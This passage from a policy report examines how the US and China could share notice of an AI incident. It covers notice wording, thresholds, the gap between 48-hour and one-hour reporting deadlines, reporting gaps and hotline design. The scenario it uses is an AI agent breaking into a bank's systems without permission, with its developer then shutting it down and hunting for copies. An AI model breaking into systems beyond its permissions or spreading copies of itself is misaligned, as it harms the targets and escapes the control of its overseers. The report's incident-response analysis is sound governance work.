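| Containment | The company has shut the agent down and is looking for other copies | The bank knows whether to expect more |
| Next contact | A named official will send an update within six hours | Questions reach someone who can answer them |

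The notice should describe the model's behaviour in words that commit neither government to a theory, such as "logged in without permission". An American safety researcher might call the same event misalignment, and a Chinese official might call it a network attack. The notice should also leave out the model's weights and any details of its hacking methods that the bank does not need to defend itself.

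The bank could confirm the times, the addresses and the damage from its own records. It could not confirm that nobody had ordered the break-in, and a government that had ordered one would send the same notice. The notice would therefore let both sides agree on what happened, but Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered it.

The governments would also need a common threshold, and existing proposals treat this case differently. *Incident reporting*, an undated proposal, covers disruptions of critical infrastructure that last more than an hour, so 40 minutes would be too short. The event might also fall outside Elmgren and Koh's definition, which covers events that need a large-scale response. But *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* would count even a near miss if it revealed a poorly controlled risk that mattered to other countries.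 By that standard, Washington should send the notice, because other companies' agents could make the same mistake.

Timing could cause more trouble than wording. *Incident reporting* would allow 48 hours for a notice. Chinese draft rules from December 2023, described in *AI incident reporting*, would have required serious cybersecurity incidents to be reported to the authorities within one hour. Under those deadlines, Beijing could know about the break-in almost two days before Washington explained it.

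The US government might not know about a serious AI incident, since American developers have no general federal duty to report one. Some developers have made narrower promises. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to notify the government when a model needs stronger protections. That notice would depend on the model's capabilities rather than on an incident.

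China has a similar gap, since the reporting duty in the Interim Measures would not clearly cover a break-in by an AI agent. But TC260 has published a method for classifying and grading incidents at generative AI services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. A shared scale could borrow from that method.

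A hotline also helps only if someone answers it. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. Calls on the two countries' defence telephone link need 48 hours' notice. Elmgren and Koh would give the new channel to civilian agencies, which they think political disputes are less likely to disrupt. One option is the State Department and CAISI on the American side, and the foreign ministry and the CAC on the Chinese side. They also want officials to use the channel routinely, so that the first message is not about an emergency.

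In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adding a joint review after each incident to compare the bank's records with the developer's. On 17 November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.
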